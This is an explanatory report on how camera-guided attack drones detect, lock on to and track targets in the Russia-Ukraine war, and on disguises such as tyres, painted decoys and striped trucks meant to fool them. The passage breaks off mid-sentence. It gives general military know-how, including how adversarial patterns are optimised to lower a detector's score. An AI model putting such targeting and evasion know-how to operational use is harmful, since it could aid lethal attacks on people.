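# Countermeasures against machine-vision drone guidance, and the retraining of the models in response

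## How a camera-guided drone finds and follows a target

Machine-vision guidance steers a drone using software that extracts information about objects from the drone's camera images. Attack drones, small aircraft that carry an explosive charge into their target, use it to find a target or to keep tracking one after the radio link to the pilot is lost. Most of the public evidence comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine. Both countries have put growing effort into such drones since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The people under attack have responded with paint, netting, decoys, heat shielding and light aimed at the camera. Developers have then retrained their models on pictures of the new disguise or fitted a different sensor. Guidance involves several separate steps, and the next step can still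 work after a disguise defeats one of them.

### Why drones carry vision software

Most attack drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, usually small quadcopters, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the nose camera. The video and the pilot's commands both travel by radio, so jamming either signal can end the flight. The link is weakest near the target, where the drone descends, hills and buildings come between it and the pilot's antenna, and any jammer guarding the target is close by. A pilot who loses the video a few hundred metres from the target usually loses the drone too. Software that can keep the target in view and fly at it needs no radio for those last seconds, which is why Ukraine is developing it, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

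It is harder to say how much autonomous navigation helps. The usual figure comes from a March 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the share of drones that successfully engage their target at around 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80 per cent with it. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, repeats the CSIS figure, so it is not independent evidence. CSIS drew on interviews with officers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the product, and acknowledges that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target. It is believable that autonomous navigation raises the success rate, but the estimated size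 of the increase could be well off.

A drone that trails an optical fibre back to its pilot is also immune to jamming, and it needs no vision software. According to the Institute for the Study of War, both armies turned to fibre in 2024 and early 2025 because their vision software was not good enough. One Ukrainian manufacturer also attributed the slow start of vision guidance to where Russian units had put their jammers. These were along the front line rather than near the targets, so pilots struggled to keep contact with their drones from launch, long before they could point the camera at a target and lock on.

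### From search to impact

A full flight with machine vision has five stages: search, detection, human confirmation, target lock and final approach. Few drones have software for all five.

During the search, the drone has to bring its camera to where the targets are. A pilot flies an FPV drone there by hand, while a longer-range drone flies a programmed route to an area and searches from there.

Next, a trained model called a detector marks objects in the image and gives each a class, such as "truck" or "tank", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The pilot's screen shows a box around the object. *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* (Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, 2026) quotes a drone user who is delighted that the software boxes a target a kilometre away that the user may not even see.

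The score measures how closely part of the image matches what the model was trained to label a truck. It looks like a probability, and developers can adjust it to behave like one on their own test images. The developer or the operator sets a confidence threshold, and the software discards any detection that scores below it. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a truck on an open road might score 0.9 and get a box. The same truck half under trees might score 0.4 and get none, and the pilot wouldn't know it had nearly been detected. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would bring the truck back, along with every shed, haystack and burnt-out wreck that scores between 0.3 and 0.5. These numbers are invented, but every detector has this trade-off. Someone can therefore hide a truck from the software by lowering its score below the threshold, without making the truck invisible.

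A person is then supposed to confirm the detected target. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026. In simpler systems, the pilot spots the target on the video and marks it, so there is no automatic detection to confirm.

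In the fourth stage, target lock, software called a tracker follows the chosen object from frame to frame, whatever its class, and steers the drone towards it. VPK.name's *«Украина лидирует в гонке с ИИ»*, a Russian repost that credits the British outlet Forces News and should be read with some caution, describes the mechanism. When the pilot presses the lock button, the onboard computer stores the outline, colour and texture of whatever is in the marked area. It then compares each new frame with this stored "fingerprint" and corrects the course to keep the object in the middle of the picture.

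During the final approach, the same loop runs until impact, with or without a pilot. The software measures how far the target is from the centre of the frame, turns the drone to reduce that distance, and repeats. If the radio link is lost, nobody can call the drone off or correct a mistake. A CSIS case study reports performance claims by ZIR System, a Ukrainian company whose guidance module is about the size of a bar of soap. The company says its system can lock on to a target from 1 km away, fly autonomously for up to 3 km, achieve a precision of roughly 90 cm, and hit vehicles moving at up to 64 km/h. These figures depend heavily on the conditions in which they were obtained.

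### Detector, tracker and scene matching

Press reports tend to use "AI" for the two techniques above and for a third, scene matching, which compares the camera image with a stored image to find the drone's position or a known target. The three techniques need quite different information from the image.

A detector needs enough pixels on the object, and the object must look like the examples in its training set. The pixel requirement may explain a disagreement in the sources. CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in optimal conditions. Two months later, a Ukrainian manufacturer told an interviewer that FPV cameras cannot recognise targets at 500 metres, according to the Institute for the Study of War. A camera with a 90-degree field of view suits a pilot who has to avoid trees. At 500 metres, its picture spans 1,000 metres of ground, so if the image is 1,280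 pixels wide, a truck 7 metres long covers about 9 pixels. At 1 km, the truck covers four or five. A 30-degree lens would put about 17 pixels on the same truck at 1 km. Both claims could be true of different cameras, so a quoted range is hard to interpret without knowing the lens.

A tracker can follow any marked patch of the image that differs from its surroundings and changes only a little from one frame to the next. It does not recognise objects, so it will follow a haystack or a plywood dummy as persistently as a tank. Tracking is harder when the target's appearance changes. A vehicle that covers 10 pixels at the start fills the frame at the end, and it may turn or pass behind a tree. Many trackers therefore refresh the stored fingerprint as they go. If the refreshed copy includes some background, the lock can slide off the vehicle and on to whatever is beside it. Combat footage from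 January 2024 may show such a slide, though footage alone cannot establish the cause. A Russian Lancet-3, a loitering munition (a drone that circles while it looks for a target), locked on to an armoured vehicle and at the last moment swerved into a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War lists the incident among reported glitches in the Lancet's lock mode.

Scene matching needs fixed, distinctive detail on the ground and a stored picture that is still accurate. It works well over road junctions and field edges but poorly over fresh snow or open water. Steckler notes that visual navigation works best for high-altitude aircraft, which can compare their view with plentiful satellite imagery, while low-flying FPV drones have no equivalent reference. The drones that use scene matching therefore tend to be longer-range models. Fire Point, a Ukrainian maker of long-range strike drones,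 compares the camera view with a map to make the last correction before impact, its chief executive Irina Terekh explained in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* in September 2026. Russia's V2U attack drone compares live images with terrain photographs loaded before the flight, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

The techniques are easy to confuse. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, described drone AI in an interview with UNN as a computer that compares camera images with "previously uploaded examples". That is a fair description of scene matching, but a detector carries no photographs on board. Its training images were used beforehand to set the numbers inside the model.

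A Russian drone that exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three people, seems to have carried software for both scene matching and object detection. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that operators sent the drone to that station and that software trained to recognise propane tanks picked the target in the last stretch. Researchers who examined the unencrypted data on a recovered computing module found images of the terrain, which scene matching needs, and code listing the categories of object to attack, which a detector needs. The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get round a building in its way, which was not a fault of either technique.

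### Training, unfamiliar objects and adversarial patterns

To make a detector, people first label images by drawing a box round each truck and writing "truck". The training program runs the model on an image, compares the model's boxes and labels with the human ones, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. After many passes over thousands of images or more, the model can box trucks in new images that resemble the training images. ZIR's model learned from open-source data to mark infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks.

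Training reinforces a model's use of any regularity that predicts the label, whether or not a person would think it relevant. Wheels and a cab help to predict "truck", but so may a road under the object or a certain kind of shadow, and there is no record of which of these the model relies on. An object that lacks them is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training images, and the model's behaviour on it is unpredictable. The score may fall below the threshold, or it may stay high for the wrong class, since an ordinary detector has no output for unfamiliar objects. A truck with a garden shed built over it is out of distribution, and so is a normal truck viewed from straight above if the model learned from photographs taken at ground level.

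Steckler reports that the best detectors able to run on a small drone's onboard computer perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. According to CSIS, Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets because these models run on cheap chips and developers can update them quickly. A small dataset probably covers fewer of the conditions a drone will meet, and CSIS says the models need continuous updates with real-world data to stay accurate. The same study lists decoys and camouflage among the most pressing obstacles to automatic recognition, but elsewhere says AI can pick out decoys and camouflaged targets that deceive the human eye. These statements are consistent only if the disguises AI can detect are ones the model has already trained on.

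An adversarial pattern is computed by optimisation to make a model err, whereas a soldier who nails boards to a truck without access to the model is guessing. Both may look like odd paintwork, but the boards may lower the model's score, leave it unchanged or even raise it. To compute an adversarial pattern, a program places a trial pattern on pictures of the truck, runs a detector on them and reads the score. It then works out which small change to each patch of colour would lower the score most, makes that change, and repeats the cycle many times. In symbols, it looks for the pattern *p* that minimises the average of *S*(*x*, *p*) over many distances, angles and lighting conditions, where *S* is the detector's score for the truck in picture *x* with the pattern applied. The rest of the truck can look ordinary. The method requires the target model, or a substitute close enough that the error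 carries over, and laboratory results may not hold in mud, at a distance or on a different model. Retraining on labelled pictures of trucks with boards makes the boards familiar to the model. It can learn one adversarial pattern in the same way, but an opponent with access to the retrained model can then compute another.

The boards can defeat the detector without preventing a lock. Suppose they lower the truck's detection score from 0.9 to 0.2, so no box appears on the screen. The pilot, watching the same video, can still notice something truck-sized with wheels moving along a supply road and mark it by hand. The tracker then follows the truck by its outline and texture, and the boards, being large and high in contrast, may make it easier to track than plain green paint would.

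If no pilot is watching, fooling the detector may be enough. Spider's Web's *Maszyna sama wybrała cel i zabiła. Ten dzień zapisze się w historii* (2026) reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have put plastic screens around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. This is a reasonable idea against a drone that searches for propane tanks by itself, though nobody has published evidence that it works. The screens would do very little against a pilot who knows where the petrol station is.

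### What the cameras can record

The software can use only what the sensor records. A visible-light camera detects the same reflected light as the human eye, at wavelengths of about 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres. It is cheap, produces sharp colour images, and needs daylight or something close to it.

A near-infrared camera records reflected light just beyond the red end of the visible range, up to about 1 micrometre. Ordinary silicon sensors detect this light, so makers of daytime cameras add a filter to block it. Without the filter, moonlight or an infrared lamp can give a usable picture at night, which is why much night-vision equipment works in this band. Living leaves reflect near-infrared strongly, so a green paint that matches foliage to the eye can look dark against it in the image.

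Thermal cameras record the heat that objects emit, mostly at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, so they need no light. A running engine or a human body stands out against cool ground. Painted markings mostly don't show up, unless the paint changes how the surface heats up or gives off heat. A vehicle that has been off for hours can be hard to tell from its surroundings, particularly around dawn and dusk, when ground and metal pass through similar temperatures. According to CSIS, the thermal camera on the X10D, a reconnaissance drone from the American company Skydio, measures temperature well enough for an operator to judge whether a vehicle has run recently or is abandoned. Thermal sensors cost more than daylight ones and usually have fewer pixels, which shortens the range at which a detector can work. Fog, rain and snow degrade images from all three kinds of camera.

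Changing the camera also means changing the training set. A thermal image of a tank is out of distribution for a detector trained on daytime colour pictures, even if a person can clearly see the tank. Ukraine's shared training data therefore includes both visual and thermal images.

### How far the technology had spread

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale. The machine vision then in use was mostly target lock, which let a drone memorise the image of a target and follow it as it moved, but the drone could not tell targets apart without a person. A Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" after almost two years of testing. He said terminal guidance usually worked on fixed-wing drones that flew longer distances, but quadcopters struggled to get within range of a target and had trouble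 with moving ones. Russia had just announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes on a target after an operator has chosen it. However, Russian forces were also reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones a day, in test groups of two to six, that found and selected targets with no operator to authorise the strike.

According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds it built that year. In the summer of 2025, a sergeant in Ukraine's 58th Brigade told The Times that his unit had few drones with terminal guidance and kept them as a last resort, according to Actualno's *Един iPad и много дронове заместват генерала*. By October 2025, the Institute for the Study of War was reporting that Ukraine had begun mass production of FPV drones with AI, according to Radio Svoboda's *Дрони зі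 штучним інтелектом (ШІ) на війні Росії проти України. Європа відстає?*.

The June 2025 verdict is now out of date, at least for Ukraine. Censor.NET's *Від навігації до ураження цілей* reports that in August 2026 the defence ministry counted more than 70 AI and machine-vision systems in use for striking targets and more than 200 companies making AI drones, and set a goal of putting the technology on every drone at the front. These counts don't show how many drones fly with the software or how often it works. Price is no longer much of an obstacle, since Steckler gives $300 per drone for a guidance module from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law. Longer-range types have moved further towards independent search. Analysts quoted in Teslova's *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (2026) say that one of these, the Hornet, finds and tracks targets by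 itself once it reaches an area. Russia has moved the same way. Its V2U at first used AI only for the final approach, and Ukrainian services date the first tests of an autonomous version of another drone, the Molniya, to May 2026, two months before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia.

Sources disagree about how much the operator still does. Steckler, writing in August 2026, holds that every unmanned system still requires at least one human pilot and that most FPV drones are only as good as that pilot. This is probably true of most drones in both fleets, but it is hard to reconcile as a universal claim with the Zaporizhzhia wreckage, or with the claim of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, that ten quadcopters sent out with no link to a human killed "a couple of soldiers" near Bakhmut about two years earlier. His word is the only evidence for that account. Spider's Web adds that Ukraine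 has used autonomous systems against fuel depots and equipment in occupied Crimea, which seems inconsistent with the ministry's ban on full autonomy.

Official and industry statements agree that a human normally decides whether to strike. The ministry says that a human makes the final decision on the target and the strike. A Ukrainian arms-industry council told RBC-Ukraine's *Год до войны без людей?* in October 2026 that most combat systems leave the decision to fire with a commander or operator. A Ukrainian commander cited in UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous drones. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that human approval is much of a check. He told UNITED24 Media that an operator is almost always under pressure to defer to the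 machine's speed and authority. His objection is strongest at long range. If the detector draws a box around something a kilometre away that is too small to make out, the pilot can approve it or fly closer and risk losing the link. Approving it without a closer look adds little to the detector's score.

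## Tyres and painted outlines on Russian airfields

One of the earliest measures that may have targeted vision software was placing tyres on bombers parked hundreds of kilometres behind the front. On 28 August 2023 a commercial satellite photographed Engels-2, a bomber base in Russia's Saratov region. The picture showed dark objects on the wings and upper fuselage of a Tu-95, a four-engined propeller bomber that launches cruise missiles at Ukraine. Within a week The Aviationist's *Satellite Imagery Shows Russian Tu-95 Bomber Covered With Car Tires* (2023) identified the objects as tyres. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* then counted at least five Tu-95s and three Tu-160 jet bombers with tyres on them. Tyres later appeared on smaller aircraft too. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* describes an undated photograph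 of a fighter-bomber with tyres up to the cockpit glass and more hanging off its wingtip pods.

### Why a parked bomber is easy to recognise

A parked bomber is among the easiest objects for vision software to recognise. It stands still in the open on flat, pale concrete, and anyone can read its coordinates off a satellite picture. From directly above, its shape is always the same and only its heading varies. A Tu-95, for example, has swept wings about 50 metres across, with four engine housings projecting in front. Developers have years of overhead pictures to train a detector on. Scene matching can also use the fixed markings and edges of the pavement.

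Tyres change the surface of the wing but mostly leave its outline intact. The Aviationist's *Some Of The Russian Tu-95s Covered With Car Tires Miss Engines* (2023) reports about 50 tyres on one Tu-95. If these were ordinary car tyres, 65 cm across, they covered roughly 17 square metres, well under a tenth of the wing area. In a satellite image with 30 cm pixels, each tyre would be about two pixels wide. A person would still recognise a bomber, with spots on it. A detector trained on bare wings may rely on a smooth, bright surface with a few edges in predictable places, and rows of dark rings add strong edges where the training images had none. Measuring the drop in its confidence score would require running the model. Tyres that hang over an edge, like those on the Su-34's pods, also disturb the outline.

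Infrared images would change too, because thick rubber warms and cools more slowly than thin aluminium. The pattern of warm and cool patches on the wing would differ from the stored picture and would change again within a few hours.

The obvious remedy for scene matching is to store a newer picture with the tyres in it. But ground crews must take the tyres off before each flight, and they are unlikely to put every one back in the same place afterwards.

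### What the tyres were for

The War Zone, an American military news site, argued from the start that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles. On 23 August 2023, five days before the Engels picture, Ukraine first used a land-attack version of its Neptune anti-ship missile, against an air defence system in occupied Crimea. A Ukrainian official told The War Zone that this version flies to a set location by GPS, then uses an infrared camera to search for a target that matches a preloaded image. Missiles guided this way generally abort the attack if they find no match. Crude long-range drones had already attacked Engels several times without tyres appearing on the bombers, so the new missile appeared to be the reason for the tyres.

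The distance to Engels is a problem for this account. The Neptune's reported range was about 400 km, but The War Zone puts Engels roughly 480 km from the Ukrainian border, and The Aviationist puts it at least 600 km from the nearest Ukrainian territory. The War Zone suggests that a smaller warhead would leave room for more fuel. Ukraine also had Storm Shadow cruise missiles with similar seekers, but it was not allowed to fire them into Russia. The tyres would therefore have been a precaution against a weapon that could not yet reach the base. That is believable because Russia can hardly replace the bombers, but it makes the five-day gap weaker evidence for this account.

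The timing fits protection against drones equally well, since drones destroyed a Tu-22M bomber and an Il-76 transport on Russian airfields that same August. A NATO official told Cotovio and Mezzofiore (*Russia is covering aircraft with car tires*) that the alliance believed the tyres were "meant to protect against drones" but did not know whether they would have any effect. Steffan Watkins, a researcher who tracks aircraft and ships, suggested they might stop fragments from an explosion overhead. But fifty tyres leave most of a Tu-95's wing bare, and the rubber would feed a fire, which even a small drone could start. Francisco Serra-Martins, whose company makes drones that Ukrainian forces have used, thought the tyres might reduce the aircraft's heat signature but that infrared cameras would still detect it.

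Sharper satellite images showed one Tu-95 missing an engine and another without propellers. They prompted two more theories, both doubtful: that the tyres were counterweights, and that the bombers were retired aircraft serving as decoys. The missing engine weighs about 3,000 kg, so 50 tyres would have to weigh 60 kg each to replace it, and a car tyre weighs around 10 kg. Aircraft tyres might be heavy enough, but a counterweight would sit near the missing engine, and this theory would not explain the tyres on the Tu-160s. The decoy theory seems unlikely because Russia had only about 16 Tu-160s, and three of them would have to have been retired. The Tu-95's engine may also have been removed for maintenance.

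A satellite image of 29 September 2023 is better evidence that appearance mattered. It shows a life-size Tu-95 painted on the concrete at Engels. The War Zone's *Tu-95 Decoys Are Being Painted On Russian Air Base's Apron* (2023) reports that tyres lay across the painted wings and fuselage, as on the real bomber beside it. Since tyres cannot protect or balance a painting, they were presumably there to make the copy match the original, which means that the people at Engels were thinking about how their aircraft looked from above. This doesn't prove that they had the same purpose when they put tyres on the real bombers a month earlier. Confusing image recognition is the most likely explanation, but some protection from fragments could have been another benefit.

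### Schuyler Moore's remark

A year later the missile explanation seemed to get official support. Schuyler Moore was then chief technology officer of US Central Command, the American military headquarters for the Middle East. In a panel discussion on 13 September 2024, transcribed in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), she gave the "classic unclassified example" of looking for a plane in a picture taken from above. If you put tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane."

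The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented a quotation from Moore as confirmation of the site's own theory. DroneXL (2024) used the same quotation to support a slightly different claim, that the tyres were meant to confuse drones' vision systems. When striped trucks appeared, Newdick's *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (2026) still cited it as confirmation. All three reports rely on that one sentence, and in the transcript Moore mentions neither Russia nor any missile.

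She was talking about Desert Sentry, a series of Central Command AI experiments, and the difficulty of sifting through the large amount of imagery her command collects. Such software searches images for targets well before anyone launches a weapon. She complained that users cannot change these models quickly. If an update takes six months, the enemy can respond the next day by putting something else on the wings. The trial she announced for the following month was mainly meant to assess how easily users could work with and adapt five vendors' models, so it was not designed to measure the effect of tyres either.

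Moore was well placed to know how such models behaved, and her remark is good evidence that many of them had trouble with tyres on wings. It includes no figures, so "difficulty" could mean that a model missed every aircraft or that its average score dropped a little. It does not establish why Russia used tyres, and it is not evidence that any particular missile missed.

### Painted outlines and darkened ships

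Tyres may lower the score of a real aircraft, whereas a painted outline of a bomber is meant to give bare concrete a high score. This might work in a single coarse image taken from directly overhead. But paint has no height and casts no shadow, so high-resolution commercial images and radar satellites reveal the fake. The outline also looks too flat from a low angle. To a drone approaching at 20 degrees above the horizontal, a 50-metre outline lying along its line of flight appears only about 17 metres deep, while a real Tu-95 has a fuselage and tail that stand up from the ground.

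The practice spread anyway, and by March 2024 the British Ministry of Defence had counted painted aircraft at nine Russian air bases, according to Euromaidan Press (2024). Ukrinform's *Russia applying decoy to save warplanes from Ukrainian strikes* relays another British update, which describes painted fighters at Kirovskoe in occupied Crimea and similar scenes at 12 or more other bases. Russian helicopters regularly landed on top of the painted fighters, making the decoys less convincing.

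The Russians painted a submarine on a pier at the Novorossiysk naval base and built a solid conning tower on it, which gives the outline some height and a shadow. A satellite image in Forces News' *Pretend planes and silhouettes of subs* shows the decoy next to a real submarine of the class it imitates. The British ministry thought the outline was probably there to confuse drone operators. The War Zone's *Submarine Decoy Appears On Russian Naval Base Pier* objects that the long-range drones Ukraine was then known to have for targets in that region flew to fixed coordinates with no operator watching a camera, so no disguise would affect them. The site thinks the decoy was more likely meant for missiles with image matching, though it doubts that a flat outline would fool an infrared seeker.

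Russia had begun darkening its warships before the tyres appeared. In June 2023 the frigate Admiral Essen was seen with its bow and stern painted black, which makes a ship look shorter in some conditions. Naval News' *Russian Navy Attempts To Disguise Its Most Powerful Warship In Black Sea* interpreted the paint as an attempt to make drone operators mistake their target. According to Covert Shores' *Russian Navy's New Deceptive Camouflage To Protect Kalibr-Armed Warships*, the first four ships painted this way all carried Kalibr cruise missiles, so Russia seems to have started with its most valuable ships.

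The War Zone had suggested that the black paint suppressed infrared and would confuse missile seekers. An attack on the patrol ship Sergei Kotov on 4 March 2024 allowed a rough check, because the attacking Ukrainian sea drones filmed the ship with infrared cameras while someone on a nearby merchant ship filmed it with an ordinary one. Covert Shores' *Russian Navy's Deceptive Camouflage In Black Sea Not Effective Against Infrared* compares the two recordings. The black bow and stern are plain in the ordinary video but not noticeable in the infrared one. The comparison covers only one ship on one night, but it is a direct observation, and nobody has one for the tyres. It counts heavily against the infrared theory but leaves open whether the paint confuses software or people using visible-light pictures.

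Paint makes no difference in radar satellite images, and Naval News' *New Technology Sees Through Russian Attempt to Hide Ships from Ukraine* describes software that uses them to identify classes of ship. The Russian navy kept experimenting with paint, and Covert Shores later found black bows with large white rectangles on two missile corvettes. One of them also had a chequered stern in the style of the Second World War.

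British intelligence thought these techniques "unlikely" to bring "any significant reduction in losses", as quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *UK Defence Intelligence reports on Russia's failed attempts to disguise aircraft* (2024). This was a forecast, and the ministry gave no count of attacks that the disguises had or had not defeated.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian bomber bases with small quadcopters it had smuggled nearby in trucks with false roofs. Ukraine said it had hit dozens of aircraft. Some reports said developers had trained the drones' vision models on pictures of old Soviet bombers in a museum, and people have since cited the attack as an example of AI defeating the tyres.

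Remote pilots did most of the guiding, watching live video and steering the drones over the Russian mobile phone network. The software on board was a backup, and in some cases it completed the flight to the aircraft. Tyres would not stop a pilot from recognising a bomber or tracking software from following it. They could have interfered only where software had to recognise an aircraft by itself, and nobody has published how many drones relied on this.

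The museum story is plausible, since developers at a museum can photograph a Tu-95 from close up and from the low angles at which a quadcopter arrives, which satellite pictures cannot supply. But no training images or test results have come out to support it. Even if it is true, training on museum photographs would not by itself counter the tyres, because museum bombers normally have bare wings, and a model trained only on bare wings would have the weakness that Moore described. To counter the tyres, developers would need pictures of bombers with tyres on them, either photographed at Russian bases or made by adding tyres to other images.

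Satellite pictures taken after an attack show which aircraft burned but not how the weapon was guided, and the tyres could only have fooled a weapon that had to recognise its target. Testing whether the disguise worked would require comparing how often weapons with automatic recognition missed aircraft with tyres on them and aircraft without. Such misses are hard to identify, because the wreckage of a missile that found no match looks much like that of one brought down by jamming. Undamaged bombers are also poor evidence, since they may never have been targets.

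Damage to aircraft is better evidence of whether the tyres work as armour than of whether they confuse machine vision. If a bomber burned with tyres on its wings, they failed to protect it on that occasion, whatever effect they had on the drone's guidance software. A few kilograms of explosive can set a four-engined aircraft alight.

Russia continued the practice after the attack. *Tires in Place* (www1.ru, 27 June 2025) describes satellite images that show tyres still on the Tu-95s and Tu-160s at Engels, along with the painted outlines. Tyres cost almost nothing, so Russia could keep using them without much confidence that they work. Russian military experts had begun calling for concrete shelters in May, before the attack.

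## Striped Russian trucks and the Hornet drone

In late May 2026, photographs began to circulate of Russian army trucks with black and white stripes. Russian military bloggers named the weapon the stripes were meant to counter, whereas outsiders had to guess in the case of the bombers. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article, cites one blogger who said the paint was an attempt to confuse the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that had been destroying trucks on Russian supply roads all spring.

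### The Hornet

The Hornet is a propeller drone with a wingspan of 2.2 metres and a body of moulded polystyrene foam. Its crew launches it from a catapult, and it carries a warhead of up to 4.5 kg. It is made by Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The company publishes no specifications, so *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) relies largely on Russian examinations of wreckage.

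Reported prices for the Hornet range from about €4,000 to $6,000. *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (Lrytas, 2026), citing The Telegraph, gives the low figure, and the broadcaster RFE/RL, among others, gives the high one. *Inside Ukraine’s most disruptive deep strike battlefield weapon* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the price at $5,000, and a German journalist estimates just under €5,000. At any of these prices, a unit can afford to use a Hornet on a single truck.

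Sources also disagree about when the drone entered service. RFE/RL says spring 2026 and Shumlianskyi says spring 2025. In *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026), an officer of Azov, a corps of Ukraine's National Guard, said in June 2026 that his unit had been receiving Hornets for almost a year. He added that the basic version flies no more than 50 km. Azov changed the propulsion, added Starlink satellite terminals, and began using the modified drones in combat in January or February 2026. The Hornet therefore probably arrived before spring 2026 and became prominent then. The modifications may also explain why published ranges vary from 50 km to the 250 km that the officer claimed.

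According to Shumlianskyi, the Hornet has two daytime cameras, one facing forward and one facing down. The downward camera may help the drone navigate and hold altitude. Hornets have also attacked at dusk, so some may carry low-light cameras. In early spring 2026, Russian sources reported a trial of a forward-facing thermal camera.

In 360.ru's *Особенностью беспилотника ВСУ Hornet назвали возможность двигаться без GPS*, the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin explained that on a typical hunt the drone flies to a chosen road, turns along it and switches on its recognition software. When the software detects something, the operator's screen shows the type of target, and the operator decides which one to attack. Okunev (2026), who spent several days with a Hornet crew, describes the next step in *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*. The operator gives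 a "confirm" command and places a cursor over the vehicle. The tracker then stays locked on the target during an automatic dive, even if the driver speeds up or swerves.

The drone's cameras can lock onto a target from 300 to 500 metres away on average. The drone can reach 200 km/h in the dive, and at that speed it covers the distance in five to nine seconds. Its motor is very quiet, so many drivers probably never notice it.

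Some Hornets miss. Shumlianskyi cites reports of automatic dives that failed because the system did not account for a small obstacle or could not manoeuvre tightly enough. Gazeta.ru's *Российский бензовоз увернулся от дрона ВСУ за секунду до столкновения* (2026) describes a video in which a tanker driver pulls on to the verge at the last moment and a low-flying drone, reportedly a Hornet, passes by. A photograph in Rambler's *Американский дрон-камикадзе Hornet прокатился на российской «Буханке»* shows another Hornet lying on the roof of a Russian van. The drones in the video and photograph had found a vehicle and reached or nearly reached it, so recognition probably did not fail. Striped paint is meant to work earlier, before the software has picked out the truck.

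It is less clear how much of that earlier stage the software handles alone, though the Hornet can probably attack without an operator. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), another France 24 reprint, that the drone can select a truck without a link to its pilot, but that the precise role of AI is unclear. The Azov officer told Altman that the whole process can run without an operator, but that his unit's policy is to leave the decision to a person. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-innovation initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike.

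### From attacks on the roads to striped trucks

Azov published a video of a Hornet hitting a Russian truck on 16 April 2026, with a red square marking the target. Two days later the German newspaper BILD reported strikes up to 65 km inside Russian-held territory, according to United24 Media. Militarnyi's *1st Azov Corps in Mariupol Begins Destroying Russian Logistics With Hornet Drones* (2026) reports that by 8 May Azov was patrolling roads up to 160 km behind the front. Tochnyi, a group that works from open sources, counted 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, according to Lrytas. Drivers who had been out of reach of small drones now had to expect them on every trip.

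The first public report of a striped truck seems to be from 30 May, when the Ukrainian site Defense Express described a striped KamAZ, a common Russian army truck. Khomenko relays that report in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. By 1 June Newdick had pictures of KamAZ and Ural trucks in two patterns, one with fairly straight stripes and the other with a swirling, leaf-like design. Both patterns covered most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres.

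The swirls are more likely the work of different units trying their own ideas with the paint they had. RFE/RL suggests that they may show the paint already changing in response to Ukrainian adaptation, but the dates leave only two days for Ukraine to retrain a model, for the Russians to notice and for a new design to reach the trucks.

The Hornet crew that Okunev visited was still talking about "zebras" in mid-July. In August Petro Andriushchenko, an adviser to the mayor of Mariupol, noticed that the Russians were painting military trucks orange instead of the usual blue. He told TSN (*Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки в інший колір*) that this might be an attempt to confuse AI, or that the Russians might have run out of blue paint. By the autumn Russian troops were also placing mannequins and dummy machine guns beside the roads, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing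 soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026). None of these reports gives the number of striped trucks, so it is unclear whether the stripes spread beyond a small share of the fleet.

### The comparison with ships

Nearly every article about the trucks compares them with the "dazzle" paint on Allied ships in the First World War. The British artist Norman Wilkinson devised it in 1917 against German submarines. A submarine's crew judged a ship's heading and speed through a periscope, using cues such as the height of the masts and the angle of the bow, and aimed the torpedo at the point where they expected the ship to be when the torpedo arrived. In the minute or so that a torpedo might take to cover a kilometre, a ship moving at 12 knots travels about 370 metres. Painted shapes that made the bow seem to point the wrong way could therefore cause a miss, even though the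 crew saw the ship clearly.

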